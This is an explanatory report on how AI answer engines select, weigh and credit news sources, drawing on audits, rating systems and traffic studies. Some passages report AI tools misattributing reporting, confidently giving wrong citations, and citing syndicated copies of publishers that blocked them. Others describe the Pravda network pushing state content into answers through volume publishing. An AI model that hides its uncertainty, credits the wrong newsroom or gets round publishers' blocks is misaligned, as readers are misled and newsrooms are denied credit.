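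Pay-per-crawl systems charge crawlers for each page they fetch. In one that Cloudflare began testing in 2025, a website sets the price and turns away crawlers that don't pay. If a page costs one cent and 10,000 people ask about the story, fetching it each time costs US$100, while fetching it once and keeping a copy costs one cent. A company that is allowed to keep copies will therefore do so, and may miss corrections the newspaper makes later. Pay-per-crawl also gives companies a reason to prefer free pages. Reliable outlets are more likely to block crawlers, and if they are also more likely to charge, a company trying to save money will gradually shift towards worse sources.

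### What a designer can do

A company can obey every publisher's block and tell readers when a block affects an answer. To obey fully, it has to apply the block to live requests as well as to its own crawlers, and write the same duty into its contracts with search suppliers. The notice can be one line saying, for example, that the BBC doesn't allow the service to use its reports. It should appear only when the missing outlet would normally be among the main sources for the question, since readers would soon ignore a notice on every answer. IPPR has proposed "nutrition labels" for AI news that would explain how a product selects its sources.

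Rewrites are a problem for this approach because an engine can obey a newspaper's block and still take the newspaper's findings from a free site that rewrote the report. The engine shouldn't exclude every rewrite, since readers may need the facts, but it shouldn't treat a rewrite as an adequate replacement for a report it wasn't allowed to read.

Licensing widely would bring more reliable outlets back into the index. The cheapest way to do this is probably to publish standard rates for any newsroom that meets a written quality standard, because negotiating separately with thousands of local newspapers would cost more than many of the licences are worth. Publishers could also license as a group, and IPPR suggests an independent taskforce to help with collective licensing in the UK. Wide licensing is the most expensive option for an AI company, but it helps most with local stories, where one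 refusal can remove the only good source.

Whatever it pays, the company can keep licensing out of ranking. The licence would determine whether an article may enter the index, and the ranking software would have no data on who has a deal or what an article costs. Licensed articles could still have an advantage, because the engine may hold their full text and only short extracts from others, and a model will usually find more to use in the longer text. Designers can check for this by cutting all the articles to the same length, running the same questions again and seeing whether the partners' share of citations falls. If the company pays by the page, it also needs to fix the budget for a question before the search begins. Otherwise the engine could save money by passing over expensive outlets, even without price data in the ranking software.

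## Judging how much weight a news source deserves

Once an engine knows which articles it may read, it has to decide how much to rely on each one. Software can estimate a news source's reliability score, whether its reporters established the facts, whether it is independent of the other sources, how recent the report is, how close the newsroom was to the event, whether a government controls the source, and how it handles its mistakes. All of these help, but most describe an outlet, and a reader usually wants to know whether a particular claim is true.

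### How raters score outlets

A reliability score estimates how far an outlet's reporting can be trusted. Raters usually produce it by checking the outlet against a list of criteria. NewsGuard, an American ratings company whose customers include AI providers, uses nine. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* mentions three of them: whether a site publishes false content, corrects errors, and separates news from opinion. The company scores sites out of 100, and researchers commonly treat those below 60 as unreliable. NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*. Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles, using at least three analysts with a balance of left, right and centre views for each.

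Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, tested whether organisations and experts that rate news sites agree with one another. They put six sets of ratings on a common scale from 0 to 1. Where raters had scored the same sites, the correlations between them ran from 0.32 to 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). The raters broadly agreed on which outlets were better, but much less on where to draw a line. Of the sites rated by a panel of professional fact-checkers, 80% scored below 0.6, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes, partly because the panel's list contained many more bad sites. An engine that applies NewsGuard's cut-off of 60 out of 100 to another rater's scores will therefore exclude a different set of outlets than it would using NewsGuard's own scores.

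Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score for each of 11,520 websites. Most raters had covered only a fraction of the sites, so the researchers first used a machine learning model to predict the missing ratings from the existing ones. Next, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of ratings that captured the most variation between sites, which was 68%. On the resulting scale, Reuters gets 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and the health site Natural News 0.00.

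The 68% probably overstates how much the raters agree. One of the six sets of ratings, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, is based on another, Media Bias/Fact Check. Several columns in the analysis were averages or minimums of other columns. The analysis also used the version of the filled-in data in which the raters agreed most. The correlations between the original ratings are better evidence, and they still show substantial agreement.

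Researchers still use the combined scores. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) labels sites below 0.33 unreliable and those between 0.33 and 0.66 questionable, which puts both Fox News and MSNBC (0.59) in the questionable group. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later dataset that follows the same model, covers 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. It gives the top score to every university site it takes from an academic ranking. That makes sense for research, but a university's press office is a poor source on a strike at that university.

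Any score of this kind gives one number to a whole website, but as Lin and colleagues point out, weak sites often reprint sound Associated Press copy and strong newspapers sometimes publish slanted articles. Many outlets also have no score. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found combined scores for only 41% of the 3,082 British and American sources in its sample of Google results, and most Brazilian sources had none. The unscored outlets were mostly those that appeared rarely. Software that treats a missing score as zero will drop many local newspapers, while software that treats it as average will rank a new fake news site alongside them. It is better to record the score as unknown and rely on other signals.

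### The case against the raters

American conservatives accuse NewsGuard of bias. In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who later became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer and competition regulator, wrote that the company had led "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media and seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a free pass. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and ratings.

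NewsGuard replies, in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, that its criteria are transparent and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores. It also argues that no government body should decide what news people consume. It sued the FTC in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism, which the FTC denies. The FTC dropped its demand in April after settling with three advertising groups, which can no longer steer clients' money according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. A judge refused NewsGuard an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm, and it appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also pressed its lawyer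 on what harm it had suffered.

The published ratings allow a partial check on the charge of bias. NewsGuard gave Fox News a middling 0.57 on the common scale, but Ad Fontes, which uses politically balanced analysts, gave it a similar 0.61. Some left-wing sites also do badly, such as Daily Kos, which has a combined score of 0.41. But as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, agreement can't rule out a bias that all the raters share.

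The complaint about accountability is stronger. NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five of its ratings, so outsiders can't easily audit the rest. An AI company could partly make up for this by using several raters, naming them, and letting outlets see and challenge their scores.

### Certifying how a newsroom works

The Journalism Trust Initiative (JTI) checks a newsroom's procedures, not its articles. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, started it. According to the Journalism Trust Initiative's *Brochure*, about 130 experts from news organisations, regulators and platforms then wrote a standard covering transparency, independence and ethics under the European Committee for Standardisation. A newsroom assesses itself against the standard and can then ask an independent certifier for an audit.

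The Journalism Trust Initiative suits countries that commercial raters barely cover; a small Namibian newspaper, the Caprivi Vision, has a certificate. The initiative encourages platforms to use its standard in their rankings. But of the 2,600 outlets it counts as users, just over 900 have published a report on themselves, and the audit is optional. An engine should therefore distinguish between newsrooms that have been audited, those that have only assessed themselves and those that have only registered. Even a newsroom with exemplary procedures can get a story wrong. The engine also shouldn't penalise newsrooms that never took part, since many can't spare the staff or the money.

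### Originality and independence

An original report is one whose newsroom established the facts. Software can look for signs of this, such as credits from other outlets, or interviews, documents or photographs that appear nowhere earlier. Publication times can mislead because a wire agency sends its report to subscribers before or while posting it on its own site, so a subscriber's copy can appear older than the original. Newspapers also change the time on an article when they update it.

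A source is independent of another if it didn't get its facts from the other. Suppose a ferry catches fire and an engine retrieves five articles about it. Four give the number of injured as 12, and the fifth, from the port's newspaper, gives nine. The four are rewrites of a single wire report, so the engine has two sources, the wire agency and the port newspaper.

Suppose four of five articles give a figure of 12, the fifth gives a different figure, and the four are rewrites of a single report. Assume also that one of the two figures is correct, and that a newsroom doing its own reporting gets a figure like this right 80% of the time. Each independent report then multiplies the odds in favour of its figure by four. If all five articles were independent, the odds in favour of 12 would be 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4, or 64 to 1. With the four rewrites counted as one report, the odds are even, and the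 engine should give both figures and name who reported each.

The usual way to find copies is to cut each article into overlapping runs of words, five words long for example, and count the runs that two articles share. A 400-word wire report has 396 such runs and a 150-word rewrite has 146. If they share 110, then 75% of the rewrite's runs also appear in the wire report. Jaccard similarity, a common measure, divides the shared runs by all the different runs in the two articles. It gives only 25% here, because the wire report is much longer. The shared portion of the shorter article's runs is therefore the better test for rewrites.

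The software should remove quoted speech before comparing articles, since two reporters at one press conference will print the same sentences and could be falsely flagged as copying. Paraphrase and translation can hide a copy completely.

Software can use links, bylines and phrases such as "the agency reported" or "police told the newspaper" to trace an article back as far as they lead. Articles that lead to the same report should be grouped together, however different their wording. This method catches paraphrases but fails when a rewriter leaves out the credit. In that case, a shared mistake, such as the same misspelt name, is a good sign of copying.

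Independence is best judged claim by claim, because tracing can also show that two otherwise independent newsrooms relied on the same person. If the wire agency and the port newspaper had both quoted the same harbour official, their two reports would share a single origin for the figure. A rewriter who phones the hospital adds something new, but only about what the hospital said.

Language models don't do this sorting reliably. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, each credited to an invented source. The models generally favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. But when a social media user's claim appeared twice under the same name, all the models switched from the government's version to the user's. The repetition shifted the probability of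 their answers by an average of 30 percentage points. When the researchers listed two agreeing users above a single copy of the claim, the shift was only six points. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but not enough. Extra training of one small model cut the effect by up to 79%.

The simplest fix for a designer is to merge copies into one entry before the model reads them. Independent reports should stay separate, because merging them would hide the agreement between sources. The models in the experiment already gave little weight to agreement between two separate users.

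### Recency, closeness, corrections and state control

Recency is the easiest signal to compute. A common method halves an article's weight after a fixed period, so with a half-life of six hours a 12-hour-old report keeps a quarter of its weight. But a rewrite of yesterday's report looks newer than the report itself, and a trivial edit can have the same effect if the site changes the date. Recording when the facts were established, if the article gives this, as well as when the page appeared, helps with this problem.

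Software can estimate how close an outlet is to an event from the newsroom's location, the place named at the top of the report and how often the outlet has covered that place before. A nearby outlet isn't necessarily independent or expert, though. A newspaper in a town with one large employer may depend on that employer's advertising, and reporters at a shipping journal a thousand miles away may understand a ferry fire better than those at the port's newspaper.

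A news source's corrections record should be judged by the share of its known errors that it corrects. Suppose fact-checkers find 20 errors in each of two newspapers, and one newspaper corrects 18 of them while the other corrects two. Counting published corrections would make the first newspaper look nine times worse, but comparing the shares corrected, 90% against 10%, correctly ranks it higher. This measure still depends on somebody having looked for errors, and fact-checkers look harder at large outlets than at small ones.

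State control is the most contentious signal. Analysts judge it from an outlet's funding, its ownership, who appoints its editors and whether it ever criticises the government. For *AI-Amplified Narratives*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Siskind (2026) put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025. She found that 57% of the answers cited media that the think tank's experts had classed by hand as state-aligned. The experts included Al Jazeera, which Qatar mostly funds, but left out the BBC because they judged that it has editorial freedom. Al Jazeera was the third most-cited source of any kind, so the 57% depends heavily on its inclusion.

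Even a correct label can mislead if an engine applies it to everything an outlet publishes. A state news agency is usually the best source for what its government has announced, but a very poor source on whether the announcement is true. Qatari funding is a good reason for caution about Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar, and a weaker one for its coverage of a Turkish earthquake. Designers should also test engines with questions in several languages, since the share of state media in answers can change with the language.

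### Models have favourite outlets too

A model may favour some sources beyond the weights its designer sets. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,340 questions about American news. For each question, the models received a left-leaning and a right-leaning article on the same event and wrote an answer with citations. The gap between the two sides' shares of citations ran from 5 to 10.6 percentage points in favour of the left. At the highest figure, about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning articles.

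The gap shrank when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and it nearly reversed when they swapped the names but left the text alone. GPT-4o could identify an article's political leaning 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name, but only 64% of the time from the text. Ordinary retrieval software showed little or no preference among the same articles. So the preference came mostly from the name, and it entered when the model wrote the answer.

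Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, got similar results with 12 models. In one experiment the models compared stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names. In another they chose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 real events, with the names shown, hidden or swapped. Larger models usually had stronger preferences, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other. Right-leaning stories were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect in this study, and similar instructions usually widened the gap in Dai and colleagues' tests.

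These models are now old or small, but newer ones still behave this way in other fields. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and research papers. Each model favoured some websites over others even when the items met the same requirements. When a model chose only one of two items, and one met one requirement fewer, it chose the worse item 68% of the time if that item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for news.

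Favouring a trusted name isn't necessarily a fault, since an outlet's name is evidence of its reliability and people favour trusted names too. But nobody chose how much weight the model gives each name, and an auditor can't read those weights off the model. If the designer has already ranked articles by reliability score, the outlet's reputation counts twice.

One solution is to hide outlets' names from the model while it writes. Dai and colleagues reject this because a model that can't see names may trust an unreliable site. That objection is much weaker if the system applies reliability scores before the model reads anything. The model could then write from articles labelled with neutral codes, and ordinary software could restore the outlets' names and links afterwards. Articles often mention their own newsroom, so the software would have to mask those mentions too. Auditors can check whether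 the masking has worked by swapping the names and seeing whether the citations change.

### Attempts to influence which sources an engine uses

Marketers call the work of getting content into AI answers "generative engine optimisation". Much of it is harmless, such as writing clearly and letting crawlers in. Siskind credits it for Al Jazeera's prominence. But she cites a large free archive in several languages that search bots can read, which would have much the same effect even if nobody at Al Jazeera had thought about AI.

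State-run networks are a more serious problem. The Pravda network is a group of websites that present stories from Russian state-controlled media as independent news. When Siskind asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, which didn't appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. Networks like this rely largely on publishing in volume, and Schuster and colleagues' repetition experiment suggests why that can influence a model.

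Signals that only the outlet controls are the easiest to fake. Anyone can change a publication date, claim to be a local newspaper or publish the same story on fifty sites. Khan and colleagues also warn that outsiders could impersonate a trusted brand, so an engine should identify an outlet by its verified web address and never by a name in the text.

Signals that take years to earn, or that depend on other people, are harder to fake. A site can't quickly acquire a long record of corrected errors, an outside audit or a history of reports that independent newsrooms later confirmed. Counting copies of a story as one report removes most of the benefit of publishing in volume, but paraphrasing software will make copies harder to detect by text matching, so tracing the sources each story names will matter more. Ratings by people are also hard to fake, but they are slow, and a new network of sites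 may run for months before anyone rates it. Until then, the engine can refuse to rely solely on a site with no history for a contested claim.

### Local questions and breaking news

The right weights depend on the question. The only original source on a school closing in a small town may be a newspaper with three reporters and no reliability score. An engine that relies mainly on scores, popularity and agreement between sites will choose a larger outlet's rewrite. Originality and closeness should count most here. Requiring a second independent source would leave many local questions unanswered, so the engine should normally use the newspaper's report and make clear that the answer rests on it alone. A serious accusation against a named person is an exception, because a small newsroom's mistake could do lasting harm.

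When news breaks, such as an explosion in a capital city, hundreds of articles may appear within an hour, nearly all based on two or three early reports. High reliability scores help less than usual, because good newsrooms also get early casualty figures wrong, and the newest article may only repeat earlier ones. The independence of the reports matters most, so the engine can wait for two separate origins before it states a figure as fact. Until then, it can report who gave the figure and when. It should also search again for each new reader, or at least every few minutes, because an answer saved an hour ago may repeat a figure that its source has since withdrawn.

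## Crediting the newsroom that did the reporting

An answer engine can choose and weigh its sources well and still not tell readers whose reporting they have read. It needs separate rules for credit, partly because the page it reads often belongs to an outlet that didn't do the reporting.

### Links, names and origins

A link lets readers reach an article, but many interfaces shrink it to an icon or a number that tells them little until they open it. Naming the outlet in the text shows readers the source whether or not they click, and it is the only credit that works when a voice assistant reads the answer aloud.

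Either can apply to a whole answer or to one claim. If an answer has five links under it, a reader can't tell which newsroom supplied which fact and may have to open all five to check one figure. A citation tied to a claim comes directly after the sentence or figure it supports.

All of these can point to the wrong newsroom. If an engine reads a newspaper's investigation on a portal such as Yahoo News, it can name Yahoo, link to Yahoo and put the link after the right sentence without crediting the newspaper. Crediting the originating newsroom means naming the outlet whose journalists established the fact, wherever the engine read it.

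*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) used software to search 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text, and found that about one in five had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies came from wire services, shared ownership or syndication (licensed republication). The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles and the software missed every rewrite in an accuracy test. Much of this copying is fair. A newspaper that prints an Associated Press (AP) story has paid for it, so an engine can reasonably link to the newspaper's page as long as the answer names the AP.

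### One answer credited badly, then well

Suppose the Eastmere Courier, an invented local newspaper, obtains internal documents about a footbridge. The Albion Daily, a national newspaper, rewrites the story, crediting the Courier, and its own reporter confirms that two councillors have resigned. A portal called Newsbox republishes the Albion Daily's article. A reader asks an answer engine why the bridge is closed, and the engine finds the Newsbox copy and a tourist website.

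> The council closed Eastmere footbridge on Monday. It had spent £2.4 million repairing the bridge, although its engineers had warned that it was beyond repair. Two councillors have resigned.
>
> Sources: Newsbox, Visit Eastmere

Every sentence is true, but the credit is poor. A better version would be:

> The council closed Eastmere footbridge on Monday (link: council notice). It had spent £2.4 million repairing the bridge, although its engineers had warned that it was beyond repair, according to documents that the Eastmere Courier obtained (link: Eastmere Courier). Two councillors have resigned (link: Albion Daily).

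The second version names the Courier because readers would not know about the engineers' warning without its work. Mentioning the documents also shows readers what kind of evidence supports the claim and that it comes from one newsroom. The engine can find the Courier through the credit in the rewrite, but it should fetch the Courier's own article and check the facts there before linking to it. If that article is behind a paywall, the engine can add a link to a free version.

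The closure now has a link to the council's notice, since the council is the best source on what it has closed. The resignations have a link to the Albion Daily, whose reporter confirmed them, but the paper doesn't need a named credit for them because resignations are public and anyone can check them. The answer no longer cites Newsbox, whose staff reported nothing, or the tourist website, which supplied none of the facts. Each link now follows the claim it supports.

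If the Courier blocked the engine's crawler, the engine could not link to an article it had read there. But it could obey the block and still name the Courier, by writing that the Courier had reported the warning, according to the Albion Daily.

### Finding out who reported a fact first

An engine usually can't tell who reported a fact first from the few articles it retrieves for one question. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues tested this in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) with 1,974 real search queries about the war between Iran and the United States, all from a single hour in June 2026. Their software split news articles into facts and comments, then grouped those with the same meaning. Among the articles retrieved for a single query, 86% of the facts and comments cited in the answer seemed to come from only one publisher. Across all the articles collected, 27% did, and the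 average cited news fact appeared at 22 publishers. Most stories get less coverage than a war, so the overlap between publishers is probably smaller for them.

The researchers propose tracing facts before anyone asks a question. When a crawler collects an article, a language model breaks it into short statements. The index keeps one entry for each distinct statement, listing which publishers carried it and when. The model that writes the answer cites the entry, and ordinary software looks up who published the statement first.

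Mobius and several of his colleagues work at Microsoft, which is building a marketplace to pay publishers, and they designed the index to divide payments. Suppose an answer uses four facts of equal value, and the Eastmere Courier was the first of ten publishers to report one of them. If all ten share the value of that fact equally, the Courier earns a tenth of a quarter, or 2.5% of the payment for the answer. If the first publisher gets the fact's full value, the Courier earns 25%. In the Iran data, paying the first publisher raised the share going to established outlets with large reporting staffs from 42% to between 46% and 50%. It also moved money from many smaller publishers to a few large ones.

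A third rule that Mobius and colleagues tested pays publishers according to how much the complete answer would lose without them. In practice it mostly rewards facts that no one else reports. The researchers consider it less robust, because an ordinary report can look exclusive when software fails to recognise that two wordings state the same fact.

The index also often lacks exact publication times. Only a third of the established outlets' pages carried a time exact to the minute, compared with 58% of the other publishers' pages. When twenty reporters attend the same briefing, publishing first may reflect only speed. An engine should therefore write "first reported by" only if it has other signs of original reporting, such as credits from other outlets. Otherwise "according to" is safer.

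### What McGill's audit found without web search

The largest test of how chatbots credit news is *AI News Audit*, from McGill University. Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested models from the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, first without web search and then with it.

The first test used 2,267 prominent Canadian stories from January 2024 to February 2026, 1,511 in English and 756 in French. The researchers turned the headlines into ordinary questions, removed the outlets' names, and put each question to a cheaper model and a flagship model from each company. When a story predated a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% gave no credit, meaning they didn't name or recommend an outlet or even refer vaguely to "Canadian media".

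The audit also reports that 82% of all 9,227 answers about stories from before the cutoff cited no source. This figure is lower because it includes answers from models that didn't know the story, which often suggested an outlet to check. Together, the two percentages imply that nearly half of the answers from models that didn't know the story mentioned an outlet, compared with 8% of the answers from models that did. Claude made 71% of the suggestions to check an outlet across the whole test.

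The 92% figure is less damning than it sounds, because a credit based on training alone would be a guess. Bridgman and Owen acknowledge that some of the knowledge may have come from wire services or Wikipedia. They also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged credits. Making the product search before it answers a question about news, and tell readers when it hasn't, would be a better remedy than asking for credits from memory.

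### What it found with web search

The second test used 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets. CBC News, Radio-Canada and the Canadian Press are free, while the Toronto Star, the Montreal Gazette, the National Post and The Logic, a technology and business publication, have paywalls. The researchers asked three questions about each article: a general one about the topic, one that mentioned details from the article, and one that named the outlet. They asked each question with and without a request to cite sources. The default condition, the general question without a request for sources, is the closest to ordinary use.

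| Model | Default: covered the article's distinctive reporting | Default: linked to a Canadian news site | Outlet named in question, citations requested: named the outlet | Outlet named in question, citations requested: linked to a Canadian news site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% | 69% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% | 64% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% | 91% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% | 59% |

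An answer "covered distinctive reporting" if it included some of the article's specific events, people or findings, so that a reader could plausibly get the gist without visiting the site. This is a fairly low bar. In the default condition, 57% of all answers paraphrased part of the article, 8% paraphrased it closely, and under 2% reproduced passages word for word.

Overall, 52% of default answers linked to a Canadian news site. The audit's figures for naming vary much more, because they measure different things:

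- In the default condition, 28% of answers named any Canadian source in the text, from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT.
- Also in the default condition, between 1% and 16% of answers, depending on the model, named the outlet whose article the researchers had chosen.
- When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, between 74% and 97% of answers named it.

ChatGPT often named a Canadian source but almost never the newsroom that the researchers were looking for. It may have read the stories elsewhere. In a small manual check, Claude's consumer app credited facts from a Toronto Star report about a cancelled condominium project to Toronto Life, which had covered the story second-hand. Other cases may not be mistakes, since an engine that relies on a second newsroom's independent report is right to credit that newsroom.

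Bridgman and Owen conclude that naming sources is a design choice, not a technical problem. They are probably right, but the figures of 74% to 97% are weak support, because the models only had to repeat a name from the question. A stronger reason is that search results normally include the website's address, which makes the outlet easy to identify, although finding the newsroom that did the original reporting is harder.

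Paywalls made little difference. The models covered distinctive reporting from 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, and with only 560 answers, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Bridgman and Owen think most paywalled stories reached the models through free versions elsewhere. In some logs, the models cited paywalled pages directly, next to long passages copied word for word, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had passed the paywall or found a stored copy.

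The results with web search come from the companies' cheaper models. A pilot with 407 answers from flagship models found no significant difference in how often they named the source, but the audit is inconsistent on whether links differed. The researchers used the companies' developer interface, not the apps most people use. They checked the apps by hand on only ten stories and found credit broadly similar or worse. The outlets were mostly national, so the audit provides little evidence about local newspapers. It also left out AI Overviews.

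OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged how much of each article an answer had reused, even when the answer came from OpenAI's own model. A second model, from Alibaba, produced mostly matching judgements, but people checked only 100 answers by hand. The counts of links and of the originating outlets' names are more dependable than the coverage figures because they came from simple text matching.

### The Tow Center's 2025 test

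In an earlier, much-cited study from February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, in versions that companies have since replaced. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Columbia Journalism Review's account of the test, reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers.

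Many of the errors denied credit to the newsroom that did the reporting. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of the 200 excerpts, and 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, yet its paid version cited republished copies for three of the ten Tribune excerpts. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. An answer engine can therefore cite a syndicated copy even when the original publisher has licensed its work to the engine or blocked its crawler.

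The Tow Center ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt. But the task tests whether a tool can trace a text to its source, which it must do to credit the newsroom that did the reporting.

The later tests cover different questions, so they can't show how much the tools have improved at this task. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, the best chatbots, including Claude, answered more than 90% of the BBC questions correctly, but Claude never cited the BBC. So an accurate answer doesn't guarantee credit to the newsroom that reported the story. For questions in Hindi, the models cited English-language Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

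### Does credit bring readers back?

AI companies say their products send people to publishers. OpenAI told CJR that it helps ChatGPT's users discover content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". Digiday reported that Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has argued that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic". According to the marketing news site PPC Land, she has also said that AI Overviews bring websites "higher-quality clicks".

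Agarwal and Sen ran the strongest test of these claims in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in desktop Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension randomly assigned each person to ordinary Google Search, a version that hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up, or Google's AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

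The main comparison covers searches for which Google would have shown an AI Overview. People who saw the overview made 0.37 clicks per search on ordinary links to outside websites, and people whose overviews were hidden made 0.62, according to the revised results. The overviews cut these clicks by about 40%. With overviews, 73% of searches ended without any such click, compared with 54% without them. For searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike, which suggests that the extension itself didn't cause the difference. The effect appeared only when the overview was at the top of the page.

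Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches, so extra searching didn't make up for the fewer clicks per search. Time on the site, quick exits and returns to Google were about the same in both groups, whereas the remaining visitors should have stayed longer if overviews had mainly removed idle visits. People were also equally satisfied with their searches. They didn't measure purchases, so they couldn't test Google's claim that visitors who click after an overview are more likely to buy something.

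Reid's statement about total traffic could still be true for the web as a whole. A two-week experiment can't detect a gradual rise in searching, and the participants were paid volunteers on desktop computers. The experiment also covered every kind of website, while Google withholds overviews from some searches about breaking news. But Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to Chartbeat data in the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. AI Overviews are one of several possible causes.

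Pew Research Center's earlier study, *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), also found fewer clicks when an AI summary appeared. It used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. On search pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on just 1%. Google objected to the study's methods and its mix of searches. The objection is partly fair, because summaries appear more often for questions, and people who ask questions may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by assigning people at random, and still found a large drop.

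Chatbots send readers to other websites even less often. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't call for such a visit, such as drafting an email, so the gap for news questions could be smaller. Even so, the 5.4% figure suggests that the chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's survey overstated how often they click through.

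According to PPC Land's account of the same survey, people who do click from chatbots mostly want to verify information or learn more about the publication cited, whereas people who click from search and social media mostly want to learn more about the story. A summary can satisfy curiosity about the story without removing the wish to check who reported it, so naming the newsroom should encourage clicks somewhat.

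None of these studies varied the credit itself. Agarwal and Sen hid the whole overview, so their results show that its present links don't make up for the lost visits. They don't show what a more prominent credit would do. In ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Agarwal and Sen recommend experimenting with much more prominent links. An AI company could easily test this by showing some users answers with links alone and others the same answers with named credits, then comparing clicks and how many people remember the newspaper's name. The gain in visits would probably be modest, because most people who already have the answer don't need the article.

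Credit therefore can't replace payment, and even payment can't fully make up for lost visits. Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also bring subscribers, information about readers and a direct relationship with them, none of which a fee per citation would provide.

### The case against naming newsrooms

Some people object that nobody owns facts. Once a newspaper has published a fact, anyone can repeat it, and newsrooms do this every day. If an engine needed permission for every fact, it would be much less useful, and large publishers could gain control over public knowledge.

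Naming the Eastmere Courier in an answer doesn't stop anyone else from repeating what it found. Readers need the name because a claim from one newspaper's documents deserves more caution than a public record. It is also reasonable to credit newsrooms that invest in reporting, especially when an engine's answer removes the need to visit their sites.

The objection is much stronger for routine facts. If forty outlets report that parliament has passed a budget, naming the one that published first would reward speed without helping the reader. A link to the official record or a good report is enough. Answer engines should name the source for exclusive findings, disputed claims, and figures that depend on who counted them.

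Credits take up space. The named credit in the Eastmere example adds eight words to an answer of 29, which is a lot, but it would add about 12% to the median AI summary that Pew Research Center examined, which had 67 words. A shorter credit, such as "The Courier reported", takes only three words. Naming a newsroom after every clause would make an answer tiresome to read, so the engine can name the one or two outlets that matter most and link to the rest.

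A more serious risk is that naming a newsroom lends its reputation to a sentence it never published. The BBC has found that people are more likely to trust an AI answer that cites a trusted brand, even when the answer is wrong, and publishers can suffer for the mistake. The engine should name a newsroom only after checking that its article supports the sentence.

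## Measuring whether answers and citations are accurate

An answer engine can draw on good articles and credit the right newsrooms but still get the story wrong. To measure how often this happens, an auditor checks a sample of answers to see whether each claim is true and whether the attached link supports it. An answer can pass one check and fail the other, so an audit needs a separate score for each.

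### Choosing the questions

The best test questions are ones people really ask, in their own words. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Its 30 questions came from audiences' actual searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

The choice of questions strongly affects the error rate. Leaving sourcing problems aside, journalists found a significant fault in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A company could get a flattering score by asking mostly about settled facts. An auditor should therefore fix the mix of settled, disputed, local and fast-moving stories in advance and report results for each type. The EBU had to choose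 its questions early, so few of its stories were still breaking when the assistants answered.

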